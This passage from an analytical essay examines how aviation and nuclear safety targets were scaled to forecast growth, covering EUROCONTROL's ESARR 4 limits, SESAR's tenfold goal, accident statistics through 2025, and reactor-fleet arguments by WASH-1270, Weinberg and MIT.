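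EUROCONTROL itself called it "a very coarse approach" to apply the same reduction to every kind of accident, because doing so ignores their causes. Its example was the final approach to a runway, where an electronic signal guides the aircraft down a set slope in a precision approach but not in a non-precision one. Only about 8% of approaches were non-precision, but they accounted for 16 of the 19 accidents in which an aircraft under control hit the ground on final approach. By the draft's estimates for Europe in 2004, a non-precision approach was nearly 60 times as likely as a precision approach to end in such an accident.

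If airports installed enough equipment to replace half of the non-precision approaches with precision ones, and the new ones were as safe as those already in use, the risk of such an accident on final approach would fall by about 41%. That is almost as much as the target requires, although neither kind of approach would have become safer. The real gain might be smaller, as some airports without the equipment may be in difficult terrain. Cutting the risk of every precision approach by 45%, and changing nothing else, would lower the total risk by only about 7%. EUROCONTROL concluded that an equal reduction everywhere was "very unlikely to be the optimal approach".

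For rare accidents, the allowance for growth is also small compared with the uncertainty in the starting accident rate. When that rate is estimated from a single accident, the draft's 90% range runs from a twentieth of the estimate to five times it. EUROCONTROL considered setting targets at the lower end of such ranges to be safe, but expected those targets to be too strict to be practical.

### How well do the two calculations agree?

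To compare its targets with ESARR 4, the draft adds non-fatal accidents and estimates how much air traffic management contributes to each kind of accident. The shares range from 72% of mid-air collisions to an assumed 1% of landing accidents. Together, the targets allow 3.7 accidents per 100 million flights, or 2.5 per 100 million flight hours, which is 1.6 times the ESARR 4 limit. EUROCONTROL called this good agreement, given the uncertainties.

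The agreement is weaker than it looks, because over half of the total comes from collisions on taxiways. Large Western-built jets had no fatal taxiway collisions in the 13 years of data. EUROCONTROL assumed the equivalent of 0.7, multiplied the rate by 97 to include non-fatal collisions, and attributed 10% of the result to air traffic management. Without taxiway collisions, the total falls to about 1.1 per 100 million flight hours, which is stricter than ESARR 4's limit of 1.55 instead of looser. The two methods give limits of similar size, but their similarity doesn't show whether 1.55 is the right number.

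### From accident rates to incident counts

While states were still starting to apply the requirements, FlightGlobal reported that the Eurocontrol Convention obliged them to comply and that the requirements would also become European Community law. The EU later took over rule-making for air traffic services and developed a performance scheme that measured safety differently.

EASA's *CRD to NPA 2014-08*, a collection of responses to comments on a proposed rule, lists three safety indicators that a 2013 regulation introduced for the scheme's second period. The first is whether service providers use automated systems to record safety data. The second is how fully states and providers report incidents. The third is the number of incidents, including those in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow or someone or something is on a runway without permission. None of the three is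 an accident rate per flight hour.

Incidents are much easier to monitor than an accident that a small country might see once in 32 years. EUROCONTROL had already suggested in 2004 that future national limits might use incident data, because data on accidents would always be scarce. A simple count of incidents also reflects traffic growth without a forecast. But the count also rises when controllers and pilots report a larger share of incidents, so a country that improves its reporting can appear to become less safe.

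## Why did Europe seek a tenfold safety gain for a threefold rise in traffic?

In November 2005 Jacques Barrot, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced the EU's goals for SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research), its programme to modernise air traffic management. The new system should handle three times as much traffic as the existing one, be ten times as safe, cut the environmental effects of flights by 10% and cost airspace users half as much.

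A consortium of about 30 airlines, airports, manufacturers and air traffic services turned these goals into a plan, which EU transport ministers endorsed in March 2009. The plan makes up most of the European Commission's *European Air Traffic Management Master Plan* (2009). The consortium expected the system for 2020 to cost about €30 billion. Each aircraft would fly an agreed path, specified in position and time, and pilots, controllers and airports would all work from the same data. Computers could then find conflicts much earlier than a controller with a radar screen and a radio.

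### From traffic to safety

The consortium set less ambitious targets for 2020. It planned for 16 million flights a year, 73% more than the 9.2 million in 2005, and a threefold improvement in safety. The tenfold improvement became a "design goal" for later, when traffic might have tripled.

Both factors follow from two premises. The first is the objective of the *ATM Strategy for 2000+*, which the consortium quotes as covering both accidents and serious incidents caused by air traffic management: neither may increase. The second is an assumption that safety has to improve with the square of traffic, because the number of pairs of aircraft that could collide grows that way:

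1.73² ≈ 3 and 3² = 9, or roughly 10.

Barrot announced the factor of 10 more than two years before the consortium finished its plan in April 2008, so the calculation may have been done later to justify a round number.

It's also unclear at first what should become three times as safe. The consortium's targets for 2020 include "no increase" in the yearly number of accidents and serious incidents and a threefold improvement in "safety level (per flight)", both relative to 2005. Taken literally, these are different targets. If traffic grows by a factor of 1.73, the accident rate per flight only has to fall to 0.58 (1/1.73) of its old value to keep the yearly total constant. If the rate fell to a third of its old value, the total would fall by 42%.

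| Relative to 2005 | Target for 2020 | Design goal |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 1.73 | 3 |
| Pairs of aircraft that could collide | 3.0 | 9 |
| Accidents per flight if protection does not improve | 1.73 | 3 |
| Accidents per flight that keep the yearly total constant | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Yearly total if accidents per flight really fell by a factor of 3 or 10 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The programme almost certainly meant the constant total. The consortium derived the factor of 3 from that objective, and the derivation only works if the factor describes protection per encounter, meaning how reliably the system stops two aircraft on conflicting paths from colliding. *2020 Foresight*, an article by Fowler, Perrin and Pierce on SESAR's early safety assessment, also says that the risk "per flight" must fall threefold. But its first safety target is that the yearly risk of an accident related to air traffic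 management should be no higher than before SESAR.

Eric Perrin, who led a safety team at EUROCONTROL, told the trade publication Airport Technology that there had been "a long debate" about the tenfold goal. He said SESAR's design target was to keep the number of accidents the same as traffic grew, and that the tenfold goal did not mean cutting accidents to a tenth.

The phrase "per flight" does make sense with a different baseline. If the 2005 system had to handle 2020 traffic, it would have 1.73 times as many accidents per flight as in 2005 under the square law. Reducing that to 0.58 times the 2005 rate is a threefold improvement. The new system therefore has to be three times as safe as the old one would be with the same traffic, but passengers' risk per flight would fall by only 42% from its 2005 level.

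### Does risk really grow with the square of traffic?

The square law fits mid-air collisions best and also suits encounters with another aircraft's turbulent wake. Fowler and colleagues apply it to "most" types of accident involving air traffic management.

However, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the public-private partnership that runs the programme, also wants to prevent accidents in which a pilot unintentionally flies a working aircraft into the ground. These accidents involve only one aircraft, so their number should grow roughly in proportion to traffic, though it might grow somewhat faster if busier controllers are less likely to notice an aircraft flying too low. If half of all accidents involved two aircraft and half involved one, 73% more traffic would require about 2.4 times as much protection on average, rather than 3 times.

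The risk of runway collisions depends partly on where the extra flights go. The SESAR Consortium wanted the best single-runway airports to handle 60 take-offs and landings an hour in good visibility, only 20% more than the previous 50. It expected much of the additional capacity to come from elsewhere. Its report, *The ATM Target Concept* (2007), lists new runways and greater use of regional and military airports.

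Suppose total traffic grows by 73%, with traffic on each runway growing by 20% and additional runways taking the rest. Each runway then has 1.2² = 1.44 times as many possible conflicts, and there are 1.73 / 1.2 = 1.44 times as many runways. Total possible conflicts grow by a factor of 2.1 rather than 3, so they rise with traffic to the power of about 1.3. But traffic per runway grows much more in poor visibility, when the target for a single runway rises from 25 to 48 movements an hour. Possible conflicts per hour on that runway would then grow by a factor of 3.7.

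In the air, the effect depends on how planners separate the extra traffic. If traffic doubles on two routes that cross at the same altitude, four times as many pairs of aircraft can meet at the crossing. Splitting one route into two parallel ones doesn't reduce that number, because it only spreads the same number of pairs over two crossings. If planners instead use twice as many altitudes, each altitude has as many aircraft as before, so the number of pairs that can meet only doubles and the exponent falls from 2 to 1.

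The square law also assumes that aircraft arrive at a crossing independently, but SESAR's designers wanted to coordinate flights before take-off so that fewer of them would meet. Other changes could make conflicts more likely or harder to handle, even with the same amount of traffic. Pejovic, Netjasov and Crnogorac (2019) point to the structure of the airspace, the mix of aircraft types, the number of aircraft climbing or descending, and military activity. The factor of 3 is therefore a reasonable planning figure for mid-air collisions in airspace that does not change much, but is probably too high for the other accidents.

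### Can anyone show that the target is met?

Even a precise target would be hard to verify. ESARR 4 allows air traffic management to contribute directly to 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights. By the rule of three, Europe would need about 130 million flights without such an accident to support a claim that it meets this limit. That is eight years of traffic at 16 million flights a year. A limit three times stricter would require 24 years.

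Brooker objected that safety targets had become so strict that analysts had to judge new systems on incomplete statistical evidence. He pointed out that nobody can fully test a risk model, and that a model of a system that doesn't exist yet gives a rough estimate at best.

The most common failures are also the hardest to model. Brooker (2008), in *SESAR's ATM Target Concept*, examined 117 recent British reports of aircraft coming too close together. A mistake or misjudgement by a controller or pilot was the immediate cause in about nine in ten reports, and at most three reports involved the use or failure of equipment. SESAR's designers hoped to prevent many misunderstandings by replacing most voice messages with data links, so that pilots and controllers would have the same information about where an aircraft was going. Brooker thought this was sensible, but his main concern was how to prove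 that each step of the transition would be safe, especially while aircraft with and without the new equipment shared the same airspace.

This concern had a precedent in PHARE, an earlier European research project that spent about €90 million over a decade on similar ideas. Its data links and tools for controllers worked well technically, but the project did not show that controllers could handle more traffic with them. Brooker suggested that the controllers may have had too little training or too little trust in the tools.

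### The programme's answer

Fowler and colleagues argued that most safety assessments in air traffic management were too narrow because they looked at how often equipment might fail. The main question about a car airbag, for example, is how many people it saves when it works. An analyst who looked only at its failures would count the injuries when it inflates by mistake and conclude that cars are safer without one.

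They treated air traffic management as a series of barriers between existing dangers and an accident. An imaginary example shows how the calculation works. Suppose flight plans would lead to a million potential collisions a year if nobody intervened:

1. Advance planning removes all but 1 in 10, which leaves 100,000.
2. Controllers resolve all but 1 in 1,000 of these, which leaves 100.
3. Last-minute avoidance by pilots and their collision-avoidance systems fails in 1 in 10 cases, which leaves 10.
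4. In 99 out of 100 of the remaining cases the aircraft miss each other by luck, which leaves 0.1 collisions a year.

If traffic grows by 73%, there are 3 million potential collisions, and the same barriers let through 0.3 collisions a year. To get back to 0.1, the first three barriers could each let through 31% less, because 0.69³ ≈ 1/3. A full model also includes dangers the system itself creates, for example when a controller's mistake puts two aircraft on a collision course. EUROCONTROL's Integrated Risk Picture is a much more detailed model of this kind.

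This approach partly answers Brooker. Nobody can learn much from 0.1 collisions a year, but 100 cases a year that get past the controllers are enough to show whether that barrier is improving. The model also helps engineers decide what to work on. The early assessment found that making the existing system more reliable would fall far short of the improvement SESAR needed, so the programme had to add new functions.

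Multiplying the barriers' failure rates can understate the risk if a single fault can make several barriers fail. A faulty altimeter, for example, can give the wrong altitude to both the controller and the collision-avoidance system. Barriers can also interfere with each other. Before two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb. Brooker feared that future emergencies could be just as "messy".

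For new tools, the analysts also had to estimate the barriers' success rates before anyone had used the tools in regular service. Fowler and colleagues acknowledged that tests can rarely show directly that software or people meet a numerical safety requirement, so they relied partly on how carefully the developers had worked. The model can therefore show only that a design could plausibly meet the target, not that the finished system does.

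### How the goal changed

The Commission repeated Barrot's tenfold goal in November 2008, when it asked ministers to endorse the plan. But its stated target for SESAR by 2020 was only that accidents and serious incidents should not increase as traffic grew. In the 2012 edition of the plan, SESAR was no longer expected to achieve the overall goals alone, and the intermediate targets covered only its own contribution. As ATC Network's *A Pragmatic Approach to modernising Europes Air Traffic Management Systems* explains, technology was one of five parts of the Single European Sky policy, alongside performance rules, safety, airports and human factors.

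An undated page from the SESAR Joint Undertaking gives a narrower target, that the yearly number of *fatal* accidents to which air traffic management contributes should not increase, however much traffic grows. The 2008 target also covered non-fatal accidents and serious incidents. The narrower version is easier to explain to the public but harder to check, because fatal accidents are much rarer. On another undated page, the SESAR Joint Undertaking kept the original slogan, promising ten times the safety for three times the traffic.

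The current online edition of the master plan is less specific. Its chapter *Performance ambition*, by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, says the future system should "continuously improve safety levels as traffic increases and becomes more complex to manage", but doesn't say by how much. If "safety levels" means the accident rate per flight, this goal is weaker than the constant-total rule, because the rate can fall every year while the number of accidents rises.

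The EU's binding targets for air traffic services have never included a tenfold improvement either. According to EASA, the first indicators, used from 2012, measured how well providers and national authorities managed safety and whether they classified the severity of incidents in the same way. For *Future challenges of safety* (2020), EUROCONTROL's Performance Review Commission was still asking experts how to measure future safety. When the Performance Review Body (2023) advised on targets for the scheme's fourth period, the safety indicator was again how effectively providers manage safety, with a minimum level to reach. Regulators can check this every year without waiting for accidents, but a fixed minimum does not tighten automatically as traffic grows.

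## Did accident totals stay flat while air traffic grew?

Fatal accidents fell while air traffic grew. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers jets heavier than about 27 tonnes, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union. Between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, their departures rose by 22%, while their fatal accidents fell by about half, to 31. An 18% cut in the fatal accident rate would have kept the number of fatal accidents constant, but the rate fell by 60%, which is far too much to be luck. The total number of accidents, most of which kill nobody, fell by only about 20%.

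### Half a century of death risk

MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes Arnold Barnett of MIT's measurements of the risk over a much longer period. He calculates passenger deaths per boarding worldwide, because this measures a passenger's chance of dying on a given flight. His figures include deaths from deliberate attacks, but he counts deaths from Covid-19 caught on aircraft separately. He finds that the risk has fallen by about 7% a year. At that rate, deaths rise only if boardings grow by more than about 7.5% a year.

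The last column of the table shows how deaths would have changed if boardings had doubled every decade, roughly the long-run growth rate of air travel.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period | Deaths if boardings doubled every decade (1968–1977 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | – | 100 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times | 93 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times | 108 |
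| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times | 104 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times | 71 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times | – |

With that growth, deaths would have stayed almost constant for four decades because safety happened to improve about as fast as traffic grew, although nobody was enforcing a constant total worldwide. Deaths would have fallen clearly only after 2007. The last row has no estimate because the pandemic interrupted the growth.

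The world average also depends on where people fly. Barnett sorts countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022 the risk per boarding was about 1 in 80 million in each of the two safer groups. The third group's risk was 36.5 times that of the top group. These figures imply that the third group had about 14% of all boardings. If that share doubled and no country became less safe, the world average would worsen to about 1 in 7.5 million, roughly its level in 2008–2017.

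### The accidents of 2025

The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted more deaths in 2025 than in any of the previous six years. Two accidents caused much of the toll. The update reports that 67 people died when a regional jet approaching Washington collided with an army helicopter on 29 January, and that an Air India crash in Ahmedabad on 12 June killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground.

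How bad the year looks depends heavily on which flights are counted. ICAO counts scheduled flights by aeroplanes above 5.7 tonnes, and Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Warns of Rising Risk in Mixed-Use Airspace Near Busy Airports* (2026) counts airliners of all types.

| Count for 2025 | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Deaths, including people on the ground and in other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 36 | 3 | 83 |
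| ICAO | 85 | 4 | 387 |
| IATA | 51 | 8 | 429 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | 101 | 12 | over 430 |

Boeing's number of deaths is so low because it leaves out the Air India crash. Boeing excludes accidents whose type is still undetermined, and the international group that classifies accidents had not yet assigned this crash a type. Including it would raise the decade's fatal accidents only from 31 to 32, but deaths on board from 1,115 to 1,356.

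By ICAO's count, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. Neither change is strong evidence about the underlying risk. If the risk had been the same in both years, chance alone would split 14 fatal accidents at least this unevenly about 18% of the time. And the crash of one full airliner can kill more people than all the other fatal accidents in a year combined.

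Even so, 387 deaths is slightly below the 400 a year that Lundberg called unattainable in 1962, and airlines now carry nearly 5 billion passengers a year.

Averages over several years are more informative, and they suggest that progress has slowed. IATA's five-year average fell from 1.97 accidents per million flights in 2016 to 1.36 in 2020. It has since stayed between 1.25 and 1.31, and was 1.27 in 2025. IATA also measures "fatality risk", which weights each accident by the share of people on board who died. The five-year average of fatality risk fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was again 0.12 in 2025.

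But fatal accidents have kept getting rarer per flight. According to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), there was one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Accident totals have fallen recently, mostly because airlines flew less during the pandemic. IATA's averages imply about 52 accidents a year in 2016–2020 and 44 in 2021–2025, a fall of about 15%. Flights fell by about 12% over the same periods, from roughly 39 million a year to 34.5 million. Traffic has since recovered to 38.7 million flights. If the accident rate does not fall, further growth will produce more accidents, a prospect that worried Lundberg in 1962 and North American regulators in the 1990s.

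### Europe's handful of accidents

In Boeing's data, the fatal accident rate for airlines based in Europe and the North Atlantic region fell from 0.41 per million departures in 1996–2005 to 0.22 in 2006–2015 and 0.11 in 2016–2025. Traffic would have had to roughly double from each decade to the next for the number of fatal accidents to stay constant. These airlines had eight fatal accidents in 2016–2025, none of them a mid-air collision.

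The European target covered only accidents to which air traffic management directly contributed, a much smaller group. The two best-known happened soon after EUROCONTROL published the target in April 2001. That October, an airliner taking off in fog from Linate airport in Milan hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway, and 118 people died. In July 2002, the collision over Überlingen killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

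The later record looks much better. Flight Safety Foundation, citing EUROCONTROL's performance review for 2014, reports no fatal accident related to air navigation services from 2011 to 2014. Those services were a factor in two accidents in the five years to 2014.

We need flight hours to turn these counts into rates. Brooker (2006), in *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, lists hours for 33 countries in 2003, which total about 10.8 million. The table uses this total for every year. It is rather low for the later periods, so the true rates then were probably somewhat lower than shown.

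| Period and accidents counted | Number | Flight hours | Rate per 100 million hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002, Linate and Überlingen | 2 | 21.5 million | 9.3 | 1.1 to 34 |
| 2010–2014, air navigation services a factor | 2 | 54 million | 3.7 | 0.4 to 13 |
| 2011–2014, fatal and related to air navigation services | 0 | 43 million | 0 | 0 to 7 |

All three intervals contain the European limit of 1.55. For 2010–2014 the estimate is more than twice the limit, but a system exactly at the limit would have at least two accidents in that many hours about 21% of the time. EUROCONTROL also counts a contribution when air navigation services may have increased the risk, which is a looser criterion than the target's "direct" contribution. The four years without a fatal accident are also inconclusive, since they are compatible with a rate more than four times the limit.

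Two accidents within 21.5 million hours would happen only about 4% of the time if the accident rate were exactly at the limit. That looks more worrying, but this window is in the table because of those two crashes, and the worst two years of a long record will show a high rate.

Waiting longer does little to show whether a system meets the limit. At 10.8 million flight hours a year, a system exactly at the limit averages about one accident every six years, and a system twice as dangerous averages one every three. The more dangerous system still has about a 15% chance of having at most one accident in a decade.

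So we can't tell from accidents whether Europe met its target. EASA's *Annual Safety Review* has the closest thing to evidence about the yearly total. It reported no fatal accidents involving air traffic management in 2014, and non-fatal accidents and serious incidents together were close to their 2004–2013 average. That fits a constant total, but the count includes near-accidents as well as accidents.

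Incident reports are more plentiful but hard to compare. In Brooker's data for 2003, Britain sent EUROCONTROL 342 air traffic reports involving airborne collision-avoidance equipment, while France, which had more flight hours, sent 21. More than half of the countries on his list sent none. Brooker asked whether countries that reported a tenth as often were really ten times as safe. When reported incidents across Europe fell by 17% in 2013, EUROCONTROL could not tell whether flying had become safer or people had reported less.

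Brooker proposed counting two events that are easier to define: aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, and cases that air traffic control failed to resolve. Dividing the second number by the first would show how often controllers fail once something has gone wrong. The first number could come from radar recordings, so it wouldn't depend on people's willingness to report.

### Did the targets lower the rate?

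The European target can explain very little of the overall fall, because it covered only about 2% of accidents. The 1998 American programme was much broader, but the risk of death per boarding had already been falling for decades.

Boeing's regional figures allow a rough comparison between places with and without these targets:

| Region where the airline is based | Fatal accidents per million departures, 1996–2005 | 2016–2025 | Fall |
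|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 0.41 | 0.11 | 73% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 0.30 | 0.09 | 70% |
| Asia and Pacific | 0.69 | 0.08 | 88% |
| Middle East | 2.10 | 0.23 | 89% |
| South America | 1.80 | 0.21 | 88% |

The fall was larger in the regions that neither the European requirement nor the American programme directly covered. The comparison is imperfect because those regions started with higher rates and could adopt methods that already worked elsewhere, and airlines everywhere buy aircraft designed to American and European rules. Still, it's hard to see in these numbers any special effect of a target that accounts for traffic growth.

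Barnett suggests several other causes, including collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of American safety agencies, but his study does not test them. Among particular technologies, terrain warning, which alerts pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, probably has the strongest case. Boeing counts one such fatal accident in 2016–2025, a period with about 285 million departures, judging by its regional rates. At EUROCONTROL's average rate for 1990–2002, there would have been about 47. If the 8% yearly decline of the 1990s had continued, there would have been about six.

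Better guidance for approaches to runways must have contributed too, and these figures don't show how much each cause contributed. Such crashes still happen, and ICAO attributes more than 10% of the deaths in 2025 to one of them.

For **collision avoidance**, accident counts are too small to show an effect. The fleet Boeing tracks had one fatal mid-air collision in 2016–2025, the one near Washington, and Brooker found two in an earlier decade. Near-collisions are slightly more informative. From 2012 to 2014, EUROCONTROL recorded 32 serious incidents of this kind related to air navigation services, and none ended in a fatal collision. Collision-avoidance equipment probably saved some of these aircraft, and a controller or luck saved others. The equipment also causes a few accidents. In two of the 36 accidents Boeing counted in 2025, someone was seriously injured when an aircraft responded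 to a collision warning.

**Newer aircraft** have much better safety records. Successive generations of the Boeing 737 make a useful comparison because airlines have used them for similar work. The oldest generation had 1.76 aircraft losses per million departures, the next had 0.88, and the one after that had 0.16. The latest, the 737 MAX, has 0.27 because of two fatal crashes that shared a cause in its flight-control software. A newer design can therefore introduce a new common-cause failure. Other improvements over the same decades, such as in training and airports, also contributed to the lower rates.

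**Incident reporting** may have helped by exposing problems before anyone died, but its effect is the hardest to measure. It cannot have done much in countries that reported almost nothing.

Finally, **traffic grew more slowly than planners expected**. RASG-EUR's *2015 Safety Report* (2016), from ICAO's safety group for Europe and neighbouring countries, notes that scheduled departures in 2015 exceeded the 2008 level. If they had grown by 3.6% a year, as in EUROCONTROL's baseline scenario, they would have been 28% above it. If they had only just regained the 2008 level, traffic was 22% below that scenario. At an unchanged accident rate per flight, there would then be 22% fewer accidents than planners expected, and about 39% fewer collisions if collisions grow with the square of traffic. Slower traffic growth would thus have brought Europe closer to its constant total even if flights had become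 no safer.

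## Who argued that more reactors require safer reactors?

A safety limit for a nuclear reactor doesn't have to depend on how many reactors there are. In 1967 the British safety specialist F. R. Farmer proposed a "limit line" for deciding where to build reactors. It sets a maximum frequency for each size of radioactive release, and larger releases have to be rarer. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk that a reactor conforming to this line would pose to any member of the public, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

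That individual risk doesn't depend on how many reactors there are elsewhere. But if a country builds 100 reactors that are all exactly on Farmer's line, it will have releases of every size 100 times as often as with one reactor. Several people therefore started with a limit for the whole fleet and used it to work out a limit for each reactor.

### A thousand American reactors

The US Atomic Energy Commission argued that more reactors require safer reactors in WASH-1270, a 1973 report about failures of emergency shutdown. Pumps stop and valves close unexpectedly in any power plant. A nuclear reactor normally responds with a "scram", in which control rods enter the core and stop the chain reaction. If the rods stay out, the pressure can rise enough to damage the cooling system, and the fuel may melt.

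Ernst (1978), in *Draft Summary of ATWS Value-Impact Analyses*, a memo from the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes an account of how the staff had arrived at their limit:

1. The country should have a serious accident no more than once in 1,000 years.
2. About 1,000 reactors would eventually be running.
3. Each reactor may therefore have a serious accident no more than once in a million years.
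4. Failed scrams may account for a tenth of this, or once in 10 million years per reactor.

EUROCONTROL also set Europe's air traffic target by dividing a tolerated total by forecast activity. But it took that total from past accidents, while the 1,000 years in WASH-1270 seem to have been a judgement. If the staff had chosen 100 years, the limit for each reactor would have been ten times looser. People also disagreed about whether a serious accident meant any core melt or only a release above federal radiation guidelines, which many core melts would not cause.

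Growth was only one reason for the strict limit. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), WASH-1270 also relied on how often reactors need to scram and on how hard it is to show that a single shutdown system is reliable enough. By 1978, the NRC staff estimated that failed scrams with potentially serious consequences would happen about twice in 10,000 reactor-years, which would mean one every five years in a fleet of 1,000 reactors.

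By then the staff expected closer to 500 reactors by 2000, and they proposed relaxing the limit for failed scrams from one in 10 million to one in a million per reactor-year. Halving the forecast justified only a twofold relaxation. The staff justified the rest with a new comparison between the risk from reactors and the risk that aircraft crashes pose to people on the ground. In the memo, Ernst assumed that each reactor would exceed the radiation guidelines at most once in 100,000 years, so 500 reactors would do so about once in 200 years. The staff found that the risk from these reactors would be slightly lower than the risk from aircraft, even on very cautious assumptions.

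The tolerated frequency of serious accidents across all reactors had thus risen from one in 1,000 years to one in 200, even though fewer reactors were expected. The nuclear industry still thought the requirements excessive. The staff estimated that the necessary changes would cost between $1 million and $43 million per plant, depending on the plant's type and whether it was already running, and that the benefits would usually exceed the cost.

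### A meltdown every four years

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, a frequency that people could multiply by the number of reactors. The study was the first large probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of accident frequency from the rates of equipment failure, human error and outside events. In its summary of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked how likely a meltdown would be in 2000 if 1,000 reactors were operating. At the study's rate, the chance is about 1 in 20 for that year.

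Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who had directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, applied the same rate to a much larger fleet. Weinberg (1977), in *Toward an Acceptable Nuclear Future*, imagined a world that used about nine times as much energy as in his day. Sunlight would heat buildings and water, and breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, would supply nearly everything else. This would take 5,000 reactors of 5,000 megawatts each:

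5,000 × 0.00005 = 0.25 meltdowns a year,

or one every four years.

Most of these meltdowns would do little damage outside the plant, but Weinberg suspected that the public in 1977 would not tolerate them. He expected engineers to reduce the rate, and he hoped people would eventually see radiation as an ordinary hazard.

The number of meltdowns depends heavily on reactor size. Supplying the same energy with 25,000 reactors of 1,000 megawatts would lead to 1.25 meltdowns a year at the same rate per reactor, though each would involve less radioactive material. Weinberg also considered a world that used only a quarter as much energy, with 1,300-megawatt reactors. It would again need about 5,000 reactors, and would have as many meltdowns as the original 5,000.

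In *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*, Weinberg calculated that if each breeder had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, 1,000 breeders in the United States would have one every 20 years on average, and 10,000 worldwide would have one every two years. He thought a company with a single reactor could accept that risk, but the industry as a whole could not survive so many accidents. He compared reactors to the DC-10 airliner. If too many DC-10s have problems anywhere, authorities ground all of them.

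Weinberg's choice to count accidents worldwide matters because his world fleet was ten times as large as his American one. If people react mainly to accidents in their own country, each country could set a limit for its own reactors, and most of those limits would be much looser. The IAEA's director general agreed with Weinberg, writing in his foreword to the agency's *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992) that an accident anywhere affects the public's view of nuclear power everywhere. That is plausible, but neither he nor Weinberg supported it with data about public opinion.

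Weinberg knew the aviation version of the argument. He mentioned a "distinguished Swedish aeronautical engineer" who had once predicted that there would be a crash every two days if air traffic grew to the level it had reached by the 1970s. This was probably Lundberg, whose lecture is in the references of Weinberg's *The future of nuclear energy* (1981). The prediction's failure encouraged Weinberg because it suggested that reactors could become safer, as aircraft had. The official goal for breeders was one meltdown in a million reactor-years. At that rate, 10,000 breeders would average one meltdown a century, which he thought would relieve much of the concern.

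He also expected the nuclear system to grow only as far as society was comfortable with it. If he was right, a poor accident rate would lead to fewer reactors rather than a meltdown every two years indefinitely. Lundberg had similarly expected crashes to stop air traffic from growing.

Besides lower accident rates, Weinberg wanted reactors concentrated on a few isolated sites, with better security and more professional staff. In *New Life for Nuclear Power* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), he still defended a world of 4,000 reactors in about 500 guarded parks, now as a way to limit carbon dioxide emissions. At the 1975 rate, that many reactors would have a meltdown every five years on average. He thought another serious accident was possible but the risks were manageable.

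### MIT's four accidents

MIT's *The Future of Nuclear Power* (2003) has the most explicit calculation. Its authors considered a threefold expansion of the world's nuclear capacity by 2050 and wanted to achieve it without more frequent serious accidents. They assumed 40,000 reactor-years of operation between 2005 and 2055, an average of 800 reactors at a time. For the core damage frequency, the estimated number of times per reactor-year that the fuel is severely damaged, they used the experts' best estimate for American plants, 1 in 10,000:

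40,000 × 0.0001 = 4 accidents in 50 years.

They thought the expected number of accidents should be one or less, because more would threaten public health and destroy confidence in nuclear power. By their arithmetic, this requires a fourfold improvement, to 1 in 40,000, but they recommended a tenfold improvement, to 1 in 100,000, which reduces the expected number to 0.4. The chance of at least one accident in the 50 years is then about 33%, compared with 63% for an expected number of one and 98% for four.

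The MIT group said that one accident in 50 years would be comparable with the safety of the existing world fleet. But at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, a constant fleet of 400 reactors would have two in that time. Keeping the number of accidents at two would therefore have required only a twofold improvement on average over the period, or a threefold one by the end, when the fleet would be three times as large. The group based the rest of its tenfold goal on its judgement of what the public would accept and on what manufacturers said they could build. Designers claimed that their newest reactors already met the goal, and the group found this plausible.

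A better reason to ask for more than a fourfold improvement from new reactors, though the MIT group did not give it, is that existing reactors also add to the total risk. If the 400 existing reactors run for another 20 years at the old rate, they alone would have 0.8 expected accidents. If new reactors supply the other 32,000 reactor-years at a rate of 1 accident in 100,000, they add 0.32. The total is then about 1.1, slightly above the group's goal of one accident or less, even with a tenfold improvement in new reactors.

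The starting rate is also uncertain. American reactors had operated for 2,679 reactor-years by the end of 2002, with one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, there would be about 15 accidents in 40,000 reactor-years instead of four. A single accident is weak evidence for any particular rate, but this record does not show that four is a cautious estimate.

### The forecasts were far too high

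The United States had 103 power reactors in 2003, about a tenth of the number assumed in WASH-1270. Weinberg had cited a "low" forecast of about 300 for 2000, nearly three times the actual number. Worldwide, only 582 reactors had ever operated by April 2011, according to a New York Times article reposted in Fuller's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* (2011).

Those reactors had run for 14,400 reactor-years in total. A letter in Inference cites an IAEA total of 16,097 by the end of 2014. The total therefore grew by about 450 reactor-years per calendar year, well below the average of 800 that the MIT group assumed for 2005 to 2055, though most of the growth in their scenario was still to come.

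The table keeps each tolerated accident rate for the whole fleet but replaces the forecast fleet size with a more realistic one. Weinberg never chose a tolerable rate, so his row uses the one meltdown a century that he found reassuring.

| Argument | Tolerated total | Assumed fleet | Required rate per reactor-year | Realistic fleet | Required rate with that fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1270 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1,000 (US) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
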